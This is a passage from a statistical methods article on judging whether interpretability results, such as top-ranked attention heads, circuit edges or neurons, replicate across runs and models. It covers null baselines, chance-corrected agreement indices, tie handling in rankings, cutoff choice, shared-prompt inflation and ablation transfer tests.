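| Shared heads out of 10 | Tail probability, all 1,024 heads | Tail probability, same four layers |
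|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.00008 | 0.03 |
| 8 | Below 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |

Two shared heads look like strong evidence under the uniform null but are unremarkable under a null that fixes the layers. With eight shared heads, the choice of null makes no practical difference.

More generally, if run 1 selects *a_g* components from group *g*, run 2 selects *b_g*, and the group has *n_g* members, the expected overlap is

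$$E[x] = \sum_g \frac{a_g\, b_g}{n_g}$$

A group can be a layer, a type of component, or a combination of the two. An uneven spread of selected components across groups raises the expected overlap. If both top tens have seven heads in one layer and one in each of three others, the expected overlap is 1.6 rather than 0.78. If both runs select every component in a group, that group adds its full size to both the expected and the observed overlap, so it adds nothing to the excess over chance. This is useful for circuits like those of Hanna and colleagues, which included every MLP block whatever the task.

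A researcher generates a matched set by replacing each selected component with a random one from the same group, without picking any component twice. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) did this for sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. Some of the random sets matched only the layers. Others also matched how much each head attends to images, by drawing each replacement from the same fifth of the heads on that measure. One discovered set beat all 20 attention-matched sets but not all 20 layer-matched sets, so the verdict depended on the control, though with so few draws that difference could be due to chance.

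That study excluded the discovered heads from its random sets. This makes sense for comparing how well two sets perform, but it would invalidate a test of overlap. If two runs share eight of their top ten heads, a random replacement for run 2 that excludes run 2's own heads can share at most two with run 1, so the null overlap would be far too low.

Pandere and colleagues use the uniform null over all heads for their overlap test, though they call it a permutation null. Their ablation experiments use a stricter baseline, with random heads drawn from the same upper half of the layers as the selected ones. If all the top heads in Llama-3.2-3B were in that upper half, the same restriction would double the expected overlap from 0.15 to 0.30 heads. The probability of sharing at least eight of ten heads by chance would rise from 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to about 5 × 10⁻¹³, so their conclusion doesn't depend on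 which null they use.

### Shuffling the labels

Random sets only work as a null for measures of overlap between sets. For rank-biased overlap or the intraclass correlation, a researcher can build a null by shuffling one run's scores among the components. For top-*k* overlap, shuffling across the whole model gives the same null as drawing sets uniformly, and shuffling within each layer gives the same null as matching on layers.

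*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* shuffled heads within layers 10,000 times in each of eight models. The overlap between the heads for lying and the heads for agreeing with a mistaken user had a tail probability below 0.0001 in every model, even Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the two sets shared only 11 of 19 heads. A shared preference for certain layers therefore can't explain the result. But the paper's lifts, such as 12.0 for Gemma-2-2B-IT, still use the uniform expectation, so they don't show how much of the overlap comes from the layers.

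Shuffling within layers also helps account for dependence between heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) points out that heads in the same layer share inputs, so a test that treats them as independent overstates the evidence. It compares retrieval heads, which look up information from earlier in a long text, with other heads by shuffling the two labels within each layer. This is valid if heads in the same layer are interchangeable when the label makes no difference.

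The shuffled data should also go through any search the researchers ran on the real data. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) studied 192 heads in Gemma 4 31B. Ablation had picked out four of them, and all four were among the top 38 on a separate score for copying text. The tail probability was 0.0013 with that score and cutoff fixed. It rose to 0.0037 when the best of three cutoffs was taken for each shuffle, and to 0.0133 when the best of three scores was taken as well.

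The paper reports 0.0013 again for choosing among the three scores at the fixed cutoff. This is probably too low. Three tries should give about 0.004, and the combined figure of 0.0133 is about what three tries at the loosest cutoff would produce. The shuffles also ran across all 192 heads, although three of the four heads are in the same layer. Shuffling within layers would have been a better test of whether the two methods agree on individual heads.

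### Correcting an overlap for chance

Chance-corrected agreement measures the size of an overlap on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect:

$$\frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}$$

The best-known version is Cohen's kappa, which researchers use when two people sort the same items into categories. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes it as suitable for exactly two fixed raters who both judge every item. Two runs fit this description, because each sorts all *n* components into "selected" and "not selected". If both select *k* and they share *x*, the counts are:

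| | Run 2 selects | Run 2 doesn't select |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 selects | *x* | *k* − *x* |
| Run 1 doesn't select | *k* − *x* | *n* − 2*k* + *x* |

The runs agree on the components that both select and on those that neither selects. The observed agreement *p_o*, and the agreement *p_e* expected if the selections were independent, are

$$p_o = \frac{n-2k+2x}{n} \qquad\qquad p_e = \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^2$$

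Putting both over *n*² and cancelling gives

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{2xn-2k^2}{2k(n-k)} = \frac{xn-k^2}{k(n-k)}$$

This kappa equals the stability index that Kuncheva proposed in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007) to check whether repeated runs choose the same input variables for a classifier. Kuncheva started from the shared items alone, with an expected overlap of *k*²/*n* and a maximum of *k*. Kappa also counts the hundreds of components that neither run selected, but it gives the same answer because those components raise the observed and expected agreement together, and their effect cancels.

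For 8 shared heads out of 10 in a model with 672, the index is

$$\frac{8 \times 672 - 10^2}{10 \times 662} = 0.797$$

The uncorrected proportion is 0.80, so the correction hardly matters. Now suppose two runs each select 500 of a layer's 1,000 neurons and share 400. The proportion is again 0.80, and the Jaccard index is 0.67 in both cases. But two random halves would share 250 neurons on average, so the corrected value is only 0.60. If the runs shared 250, the proportion would be 0.50 and the corrected value 0. Kuncheva showed the same effect with random rankings, where the Jaccard index rose steadily with the size of the sets while the corrected index stayed near zero.

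Selections this large do occur. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, fine-tuned a speech model with nine seeds and compared which 20% of the input mattered most in each copy. Two random selections of that size share 20% of their members on average, so an overlap of 0.2 is no evidence of agreement beyond chance. At fine time resolution, LIME, a widely used method, barely beat a baseline of shuffled scores in most cases. The study selected parts of the input rather than of the model, but chance overlap is calculated the same way.

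A null baseline is also needed when a method describes what a component does by a subspace, which is a set of directions in the component's activity. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that random subspaces overlap more when they take up a larger share of the available dimensions. Its formula gives an expected overlap of 0.25 for two 16-dimensional subspaces in a 64-dimensional space. For each combination of sizes, the paper draws 200 random pairs and uses the 99th percentile of their overlap as its threshold.

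The expected overlap can be calculated under any null. With 1,024 heads, sharing 8 of the top 10 gives a corrected value of 0.80 under the uniform null and 0.78 under a null that restricts both top tens to the same four layers. As long as chance accounts for only a small part of the overlap, the choice of null affects the corrected value much less than it affects the tail probability.

### More than two runs, or sets of different sizes

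Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, extended the index to any number of runs, which may select different numbers of components. They compared 15 existing measures and found that none had all five of the properties they wanted, which include a fixed range and a correction for chance. If a share *p_i* of the *R* runs selects component *i*, and a run selects *k̄* components on average, their measure is

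$$\hat{\Phi} = 1 - \frac{\frac{R}{R-1}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\bar{k}\,(1-\bar{k}/n)}$$

A component adds nothing to the sum if every run or no run selects it, and it adds the most if half the runs do. The denominator is the average value the sum would have if each run chose its components at random.

The three runs in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* selected eight, seven and six heads. Four heads appeared in some runs but not all, and each adds 1/3 to the numerator. The runs selected seven heads on average, so in a model with a few hundred heads the measure is about 0.81. The average Jaccard index for the same runs is 0.69.

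When all the sets are the same size, this measure equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs of runs. It also equals Fleiss' kappa, the usual extension of kappa to several raters. Nogueira and colleagues used this equivalence to derive confidence intervals and a test for whether one method is more stable than another. If all the runs are bootstrap samples of one dataset, the intervals don't account for variation between datasets.

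Nogueira and colleagues adopt a scale on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. Caban warns that a similar scale for kappa came from behavioural research with human raters and has no special authority in AI evaluation. The same caution applies here, especially because a value of 0.75 against a uniform null could be much lower against a stricter null.

### Drawing sets in proportion to their scores

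A score-weighted null draws components at random but gives those with higher scores a better chance of selection. This accounts for components that tend to rank highly anyway. Choosing the source of the weights is difficult.

Suppose two runs each select one of four heads. Both give head A a score of 0.7 and the others 0.1, so both select A. Under the uniform null, they would agree 25% of the time. If each run instead drew a head in proportion to its own scores, they would agree 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52% of the time. This second null is higher because both runs give A a high score, which is the agreement the researchers want to measure. An overlap close to the second null can therefore mean that the runs don't agree, or that their scores already agree and selecting the top *k* adds little.

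Sheng and Fu used a null of this kind in the study whose top-ten heads depended on how they broke ties. They trained dense and sparse transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. The sparse models had a fixed share of their weights held at zero. They then compared "structural edge bundles", which are groups of connections that have the same layer, the same types of component at each end, and the same relation to the circuits for simpler proofs. Bundles don't depend on head numbers, so they are better than individual heads for comparing separately trained models.

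For proofs that both models got right, the top ten bundles in the dense and 75%-sparse models had an average Jaccard index of 0.163. The uniform null gave 0.126 (tail probability 0.04), and the score-weighted null gave 0.155 (tail probability 0.32). For near misses, the index was 0.142, compared with 0.117 under the uniform null and 0.137 under the score-weighted null. So the overlap is slightly higher than random selection would give, and about what selection weighted by the two models' scores would give.

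Both nulls were also strict because they drew only from bundles that had appeared in at least one top ten in the same set of comparisons. The uniform baseline of 0.126 implies a pool of only about 45 bundles, and drawing from every possible bundle would give a lower baseline. Sheng and Fu also point out that failing to reject a null doesn't prove that the overlap is due to chance.

The 75%-sparse model had the least overlap with the dense model of the four compared with it. The last column gives the chance-corrected Jaccard index.

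| Model compared with the dense one | Observed | Score-weighted null | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% sparse | 0.287 | 0.215 | 0.09 |
| 50% sparse | 0.326 | 0.186 | 0.17 |
| 75% sparse | 0.163 | 0.155 | 0.01 |
| 90% sparse | 0.167 | 0.109 | 0.07 |

Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same model, changing only the extraction seed. The repeat ceiling, a Jaccard index of 0.78 to 0.80, was only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 that random sets of the same size scored for the 75%-sparse model. The null drew each random set of up to ten bundles from those the extraction had found. A baseline that high implies that there were often only 11 or 12 to choose from, so almost any two selections of ten would have overlapped heavily.

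After correction, the agreement between repeats is only about 0.13 for the sparse model and about 0.45 for the dense model, where the null was about 0.6. The order of the bundles was much more repeatable. Rank-biased overlap was 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.40 for shuffled rankings, or 0.76 to 0.80 after correction. The extraction was therefore fairly stable, but comparing top tens chosen from a dozen candidates was a poor way to show it.

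A separate analysis scored individual weights and summed the scores within each of the 1,024 heads. Over nine tasks, the ten highest-scoring heads in the dense and 75%-sparse models had an average Jaccard index of 0.0058, compared with 0.0053 if heads were picked uniformly at random. That is one shared head in total, compared with 0.9 expected by chance. Head numbers needn't correspond between separately trained models, so this is weak evidence that the models work differently.

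### Running the analysis on an untrained network

Comparisons with random sets and shuffled labels don't show whether the method would find the same kind of result in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the many regions it tested.

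The paper describes similar results in AI. Simple classifiers called probes were trained to tell from the activity of the language model BERT whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For labelling words by part of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

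In a third test, probes predicted the location of places from their names in Pythia-160M. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer, so the comparison could isolate what the layers had added. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained model's later layers did clearly better.

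Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with the features that sparse autoencoders extract. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. The random versions used either the weights from before training, noise with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, or the same kind of noise with the trained embeddings kept. In the largest model, automatic explanations of features scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained one, but in the smallest, the random versions scored lower.

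In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random models mostly responded to one or a few. A feature that is active only on the word "the" is easy to explain, and it can exist without any training. Heap and colleagues conclude that high explanation scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

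Some methods pass this test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the individual dimensions of three language models and repeated the search on untrained versions. None of 175 candidate features reached the threshold in untrained Qwen or Gemma. In untrained Mistral, 11 did, and a search without predefined candidates returned one further "feature", a meaningless mixture of tokens. The paper used only one random network per model, so it doesn't measure how much these counts vary from one random network to another.

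These studies tested the quality of explanations rather than the agreement between two rankings. To adapt the method to replication, a researcher has to make sure the random networks are related to each other in the same way as the real ones. If the two runs analysed one model with different prompts, both null runs should use the same random weights. A random network's heads also differ in how much they affect the output, and these differences stay the same when the prompts change, so the null agreement could be high, in which case a repeatable ranking would not be evidence of a learned mechanism. If the runs analysed two separately trained models, each null run needs its own random weights.

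An untrained network usually can't perform the behaviour, so its importance scores measure changes in a meaningless output. Its rankings can still reveal agreement that comes from the architecture or the code, for example if heads near the output always score higher. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests a partly trained model, which may be a better comparison for a claim about a skill that appears late in training.

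### When a strict null removes part of the finding

If a team claims that a behaviour depends on heads in layers 9 to 12, a null that matches on layers removes the evidence for that claim. Score-weighted nulls have the same problem when the weights come from the runs being compared. A stricter null therefore isn't always better, because a result that fails to beat it may still contain real agreement.

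For layers, the solution is to test the two parts of the claim separately. Suppose a model has 32 layers of 32 heads, and two runs select these numbers of heads:

| | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Run 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Adding up the smaller head count in each layer gives 9, so the runs agree on the layer for nine of their ten heads. If run 2 had picked heads at random from the whole model, the runs would have agreed on the layer for about 1.2 heads. Suppose only three of the heads themselves are the same in both runs. Given the number of heads each run has in each layer, chance would produce 0.9 shared heads and the maximum is 9, so the chance-corrected agreement on heads is (3 − 0.9)/(9 − 0.9) = 0.26. The team can report that the layers replicated well but most of the individual heads didn't. A uniform null would have missed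 this difference, because three shared heads out of ten are highly significant against it.

For score-weighted nulls, researchers can take the weights from a separate source, such as each head's average importance across unrelated tasks. Agreement above that baseline would show that the runs share components specific to the behaviour. If the runs only match the baseline, their agreement could still be real, but it would involve heads that matter for almost every task.

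Comparing a trained network with an untrained one measures how much training added. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding from such a comparison that BERT's other layers contain no information about parts of speech, since much of that information is already in the embeddings and survives random layers. Likewise, if late layers matter most in two untrained networks, the same pattern in trained networks is still a fact about them, but it isn't evidence that they learned the same mechanism.

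## Finding agreement produced by ties, cut-offs and shared data

Two rankings can agree because of how researchers produced or compared them. A null baseline may not reveal this if it randomizes the components but leaves out the step that created the agreement.

### Tied scores

Sheng and Fu compared attention heads as well as bundles of connections in their dense and 75%-sparse models. They extracted a circuit from each model, counted how many of the circuit's connections passed through each head, and took the ten heads with the highest counts. Counts are whole numbers, so many heads had equal scores, and the code broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads.

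With this rule, the top tens had an average Jaccard index of 0.666 on proofs that both models got right, or about eight shared heads out of ten. When Sheng and Fu kept the same circuits and scores but chose at random among heads with equal scores, the index fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head on average. For near misses, it fell from 0.554 to 0.027.

In an invented example, a model has 12 heads, numbered 0 to 11, and two runs each select four. In run 1, head 9 scores 3 and the rest score 2. In run 2, head 6 scores 3 and the rest score 2.

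| How ties are resolved | Run 1 selects | Run 2 selects | Shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| List order | 9, 0, 1, 2 | 6, 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| At random | 9 and any three others | 6 and any three others | 1.3 on average |

A different head stands out in each run, but the runs still share three of their top four heads because the rest are tied and list order fills the remaining places with heads 0, 1 and 2 both times. Breaking the ties at random would give about 1.3 shared heads on average, the same as two random sets of four. Depending on how the ties are broken, the runs could share anywhere from none to all four of their heads.

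Sheng and Fu's two random baselines did not expose the problem because they left out the list order, which made the observed overlap look far above chance. One drew sets of ten from the 31 heads that had appeared in at least one top ten, which gave an index of 0.199 and a tail probability below 0.001. The other drew connections at random and grouped them by head, which gave 0.250. A null that shuffles the scores among the heads and then breaks ties by the same list order would have worked better. In the example, doing this to run 2's scores gives an average of 3.1 shared heads, so the observed 3 is no better than chance.

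Another warning sign was the overlap between models trained from different seeds. With ties broken by list order, the overlap on proofs that both models got right ranged from 0.563 for dense models to 0.953 for 90%-sparse ones. Head numbers are arbitrary after retraining, so near-perfect agreement on them suggests that something in the analysis depends on the numbering. Sheng and Fu did not report random tie-breaking for these comparisons.

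Random tie-breaking has the opposite bias, because it makes even identical scores appear to disagree. If we compare run 1 in the example with itself and break ties separately each time, the two selections share only 1.8 of their four heads on average. The index of 0.028 is therefore weak evidence that the two models use different heads, and mainly shows that the counts can't identify a top ten. Scores with few or no ties are more informative. In another pair of models, Sheng and Fu instead ranked heads by the measured effect of ablating or patching each one, and the dense and sparse top tens had an index of 0.0058, which is about chance.

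Ties are likely whenever a score is a count, a rounded number or a value that is often exactly zero. The simplest remedy is to move the cutoff to a gap between tied groups, so that each group is entirely in or out. If that isn't possible, researchers can calculate the average overlap over all ways of breaking the ties. Corsi and Urbano give a formula that makes this easy. If a component belongs to a tied group that occupies ranks *t* to *b*, its chance of being in the top *k* is

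$$c(k) = \begin{cases} 0 & k < t \\ \dfrac{k-t+1}{b-t+1} & t \le k < b \\ 1 & k \ge b \end{cases}$$

The expected number of shared components is the sum, over all components, of the chance of selection in one run times the chance in the other. In the example, the tied heads occupy ranks 2 to 12, so each has a 3/11 chance of making the top four. Heads 9 and 6 each contribute 3/11, and the other ten contribute (3/11)² each, for a total of 1.29.

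### Ties in rank-biased overlap

Resolving ties by a shared order also inflates rank-biased overlap. Corsi and Urbano found ties in 72% of the rankings submitted to a series of search-engine evaluations, and showed that breaking them by document ID raised the scores. They describe three versions of RBO that handle ties directly. Each replaces the agreement at depth *d* with a different quantity:

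$$A^w_d = \frac{2X_d}{|S_d|+|L_d|} \qquad A^a_d = \frac{\sum_i c_{1i}c_{2i}}{d} \qquad A^b_d = \frac{\sum_i c_{1i}c_{2i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_{1i}^2}\sqrt{\sum_i c_{2i}^2}}$$

In the first version, RBO^w, tied components all take the top rank of their group. The sets *S_d* and *L_d* can therefore contain more than *d* components, and *X_d* is the number of components they share. In the other two, *c*₁ᵢ and *c*₂ᵢ are component *i*'s chances of being in the top *d* of each ranking. RBO^a is the average RBO over every way of breaking the ties. RBO^b divides by a smaller number to correct for the information that ties remove, so a ranking always scores 1 when compared with itself.

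| Treatment | Meaning of a tie | RBO in the 12-head example, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| List order | Ignored | 0.77 |
| RBO^w | The heads really have the same rank | 0.90 |
| RBO^a | Their order is unknown | 0.58 |
| RBO^b | Their order is unknown, with a correction for lost information | 0.75 |

Unrelated rankings of 12 heads without ties would have an average RBO of 0.60, so only RBO^a shows directly that these runs agree no more than chance. The other two versions give the runs higher scores for tying mostly the same heads. If every head were tied in both rankings, RBO^w and RBO^b would both be 1, even though neither run would have ranked any head above another.

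RBO^a is therefore the best choice when ties are arbitrary, such as when a score is too coarse to separate the heads. Corsi and Urbano recommend it over breaking ties at random, which gives the same result on average but adds noise. RBO^b can still be useful with a null that keeps the ties. In the example, shuffling run 2's scores gives an average RBO^b of 0.77, so the observed 0.75 is no higher than expected by chance. RBO^w suits scores where a tie means the heads are really equal, such as a score that only records whether a head survived pruning.

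The choice of how to handle ties matters most when the ties are near the top of the ranking. It changed rank-biased overlap (RBO) by more than 0.01 in about 12% of comparisons in the search data, and in about 70% of comparisons in simulated rankings where about half of the items were tied.

### The choice of cutoff

Pandere and colleagues measured the overlap in edges between base and instruction-tuned models at five cutoffs. The table gives the Jaccard index.

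| Model | *k* = 10 | *k* = 20 | *k* = 50 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Their threshold for high overlap was 0.6, and their threshold for low overlap was 0.3. With *k* = 10, all three models have high overlap, and the models look equally stable. With *k* = 1,000, none does. (Pandere and colleagues say that all three would count as low at that cutoff, but 0.35 to 0.47 is in the range between their two thresholds.)

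The conclusions are based on *k* = 50, where only Llama passes. Its two top-50 sets share 38 edges, which gives an index of 0.613. If they had shared 37, the index would have been 0.587 and Llama would have received the same label as the other two. The difference between Llama and Qwen is clear from *k* = 50 onwards, but Llama's "high" label depends on one edge.

Overlap often falls as *k* grows because scores lower in the ranking are closer together, so small errors can move more components across the cutoff. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) avoids the choice of a single *k* by comparing rankings at many depths. With *p* = 0.9, RBO for the edges was 0.83 in Llama and Gemma but only 0.53 in Qwen. Qwen's leading edges had changed more than the others', even though the two rankings shared eight of their top ten edges in every model.

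A large cutoff can also create agreement. If two runs each select *k* of *n* components at random, their Jaccard index averages about *k*/(2*n* − *k*), which rises to 1 when *k* = *n*. If each set contains more than half of the components, the two sets have to overlap. For example, two sets of 108 heads from a model with 144 must share at least 72, so their index can't be below 0.50.

Suppose two runs on a model with 144 heads put the same 14 heads at the top and rank the other 130 at random. For *k* of at least 14, their top-*k* lists share 14 + (*k* − 14)²/130 heads on average.

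| *k* | Shared heads | Jaccard index | Jaccard index for random sets | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14.0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 14.3 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 19.2 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 80 | 47.5 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 120 | 100.4 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

The Jaccard index falls and then rises to 0.72, although the runs agree only on the first 14 heads. Chance-corrected agreement keeps falling towards zero.

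The size of the pool can also distort a comparison between models. Sheng and Fu compared the top ten bundles in dense and sparse models before reinforcement learning. On one set of prompts, the Jaccard index was 0.41 for four-layer models and 0.14 for eight-layer models. Random sets of the same size scored 0.39 and 0.14, so most of the difference arose because the four-layer circuits had fewer bundles to choose from.

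### Finding where agreement ends

Researchers can plot the overlap for every *k*, next to the values expected by chance and the repeat ceiling, instead of reporting it at only one cutoff. Genomics researchers call a plot of the shared proportion against *k* a correspondence-at-the-top plot.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) checked a result over a range of cutoffs in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They ranked neurons by importance for 46 tasks in six models and selected the top 0.1% for each task. Pairs of tasks in the same domain, such as language or physical reasoning, had an average Jaccard index of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for pairs from different domains. They report that the pattern also held for selections from 0.05% to 5%. Comparing the two kinds of pair at the same cutoff matters because the overlap expected by chance rises with the share selected.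 Two random selections from the same pool would have an index of about 0.05% if each took 0.1% of the neurons, and about 2.6% if each took 5%.

A correspondence curve shows where agreement ends more directly. As *Segmented correspondence curve regression model for quantifying reproducibility of high-throughput experiments* (2018) explains, it plots the share of all candidates that pass a threshold in both lists. If *X_k* components are in both top-*k* sets and *t* = *k*/*n*, the curve is

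$$\Psi(t) = \frac{X_k}{n}$$

Identical rankings give Ψ(*t*) = *t*, and unrelated ones give about *t*². In the example with 14 agreed heads, the curve follows Ψ(*t*) = *t* up to *t* = 14/144, or about 0.10, then suddenly flattens because selecting a few more heads adds almost no shared ones. With real data the bend is usually more gradual. The 2018 paper also describes a regression that estimates how other factors affect the whole curve, which could let a team compare scoring methods without choosing a cutoff.

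*Measuring reproducibility of high-throughput experiments* (Li and colleagues, 2011) introduced a way to turn this idea into a cutoff. Its irreproducible discovery rate (IDR) is modelled on the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among a study's findings. The method assumes that the candidates are a mixture of a reproducible group, whose scores are generally higher and correlate between the runs, and an irreproducible group, whose scores are unrelated between the runs. Fitting this mixture gives each candidate a probability of belonging to the irreproducible group. The IDR of a selection is the average of these probabilities over its members.

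If the five leading heads have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.60, the IDR is 0.04 for the first four and 0.15 for all five. A team that allows an IDR of at most 0.05 would therefore keep only the first four.

Genomics experiments typically have thousands of candidates. A model with 144 heads, only a few of which matter, may have too few to fit the mixture reliably. Neurons and edges are more suitable because there are more of them. The method also can't tell real reproducibility from shared errors, since both make the scores correlate. Unimportant heads could also have small but consistent scores, which don't fit either group in the mixture well.

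Researchers can inflate agreement between two runs by choosing the cutoff at which the runs agree best. It is safer to estimate the cutoff from repeated analyses of one model and keep it fixed when comparing that model with another. If a team does search for the best cutoff, it needs to repeat the search on its null runs.

### Runs that share data

Two runs that use the same prompts share some of their sampling error. If the prompts happen to favour a particular head, it may rank too highly in both runs. Let *r** be the correlation between the true scores, *ρ_A* and *ρ_B* the reliabilities, and *c* the correlation between the errors. The expected correlation between the measured scores is

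$$r_{\mathrm{obs}} = r^*\sqrt{\rho_A\rho_B} + c\sqrt{(1-\rho_A)(1-\rho_B)}$$

With separate prompts, *c* should be close to zero, so the second term nearly disappears. Suppose both reliabilities are 0.6 and the true correlation is 0.5. The expected correlation is then 0.30 with separate prompts, but 0.50 if the runs share prompts and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The inflation is worst when the scores are unreliable, because more of their variation is error.

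Vicidomini measured this inflation when comparing how internal directions for truth are arranged in different language models. Each model was analysed on four samples of sentences, each drawn with a different seed. Models analysed with the same seed shared the same sentences, so Vicidomini used the agreement between different seeds as the main result and the same-seed comparison as a control. For Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-3B, sharing sentences raised the correlation by 0.035, with a standard error of 0.016.

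This effect is small, but it comes from one pair of models and concerns directions rather than component rankings. In the published table, Llama-3.2-3B's reliability of 0.797 is the second lowest of the fourteen on the subjects used for the main comparison, although Vicidomini describes the pair as the two most reliable models in the study. With reliabilities of 0.875 and 0.797, the second term in the formula could not exceed 0.16, but inflation could be much larger for less reliable rankings.

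The same design works for importance scores. A team can draw two sets of prompts, analyse both models on each, and compare model A on the first set with model B on the second. The extra agreement when both models are analysed on the same set estimates how much sharing prompts inflates agreement. Shared prompts are still useful for testing whether a particular head matters more in one model than the other, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the errors they have in common.

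At the extreme, two runs may have exactly the same data. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* studied prompts containing a sequence of the symbols B and C, and selected heads that respond to how many of each there are. Three of its four arrangements of the symbols fix the order, so each count has only one possible prompt. In these arrangements, runs with five different seeds selected identical heads, for a Jaccard index of 1.000. In the fourth, the seed shuffled the symbols, and the selected heads varied between seeds.

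The perfect scores show only that the same input gives the same output, and the paper says they don't test stability on new prompts. Its selection step nominally used 48 prompts per count, but in the fixed arrangements these were 48 copies of one prompt. Researchers should report the number of distinct prompts and check that changing a seed actually changes the data.

### Leaving out runs

Suppose a team completes five runs. Each pair among the first four has a Jaccard index of 0.8, and the fifth run has an index of 0.2 with each of the others. The average over all ten pairs is 0.56 and the minimum is 0.2. If the team drops the fifth run as an outlier, both become 0.8, and mixed evidence looks like consistent replication.

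*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* discloses a gap of this kind. Its minimum overlap of 0.56 for the shuffled arrangement covers only three of the five seeds. Its results for removing and patching the heads cover all five, so a reader could easily assume that the minimum does too. Someone who reported only the second and third seeds could claim an overlap of 0.86.

Five seeds make ten pairs, of which only three are known. The average over all ten could be anywhere from 0.21, if the two missing sets shared no heads with any other set, to 0.81, if both were identical to the second published set. The missing sets are probably not that extreme, but three pairs aren't enough to establish how stable the selection is over five seeds. The paper also reports another result for the shuffled arrangement, with sets of seven or eight heads, but notes that these may not come from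 the same five runs, since one of the published sets has only six.

To prevent selective counting, a team should decide the number of runs and the reasons for excluding one before it calculates any overlap. It should then list every completed run and give the result with and without the exclusions. A crash or a failure to learn the task can justify an exclusion, but low agreement with the other runs can't, because the team is trying to measure agreement.

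Leaving out items can have a similar effect. Vicidomini's main comparison kept only the subjects on which a model's internal direction could separate true from false statements reasonably well. For the model OLMo-2-1B, this left 13 of 33 subjects and raised the reliability from 0.586 to 0.905. The filter is defensible because it doesn't select subjects for their agreement between samples, and Vicidomini reports both figures. But the higher figure applies only to the subjects that passed, just as high agreement among heads with large scores doesn't show that the rest of the ranking agrees.

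## Testing whether the shared components do the same work

Researchers have to intervene on the models to test whether the components from two runs have the same function. Overlap statistics can't show this, because the same heads can function differently in each run, and the two models can also use different heads for the same function.

A head's score can even change sign while its function stays the same. Copy-suppression heads make a model less likely to repeat an earlier word that it was about to predict. In GPT-2 small, they hurt performance on the Mary-and-John task because they suppress the right answer, "Mary". Tigges and colleagues found that these heads help in Pythia models because they suppress "John", which appears twice. Someone comparing signed scores would wrongly conclude that the heads had changed function.

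### The transfer test

A transfer test measures how well the components from run A account for the behaviour in run B. Let *S_A* and *S_B* be the top-*k* sets from runs A and B, and let *E_B*(*S*) be the drop in the behaviour caused by ablating *S* in run B's model.

1. Find the heads in run B's model that correspond to *S_A*.
2. Ablate them all together, on prompts that neither run used for its ranking, and record *E_B*(*S_A*).
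3. Do the same with run B's own top-*k* set to get *E_B*(*S_B*).
4. Replace each head from step 1 with a random head from the same layer and ablate that set. Repeat this many times and take the average, *E_B*(*R*).
5. Divide the effect of A's set by the effect of B's own set. To correct for what random heads would do, subtract their average effect from both:

$$\text{share} = \frac{E_B(S_A)}{E_B(S_B)} \qquad\qquad \text{corrected share} = \frac{E_B(S_A)-E_B(R)}{E_B(S_B)-E_B(R)}$$

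Suppose ablating B's own set lowers the logit difference by 2.8, ablating A's set lowers it by 2.1, and ablating random sets lowers it by 0.4 on average. A's set then has 75% of the effect of B's own, or 71% after subtracting the random sets' average from both. Step 2 uses new prompts because B's set has an unfair advantage on the prompts used to select it. Ablating the whole set at once also captures the effect of heads that back each other up, which Saha Roy's measure of retained importance misses because it adds up scores for single heads.

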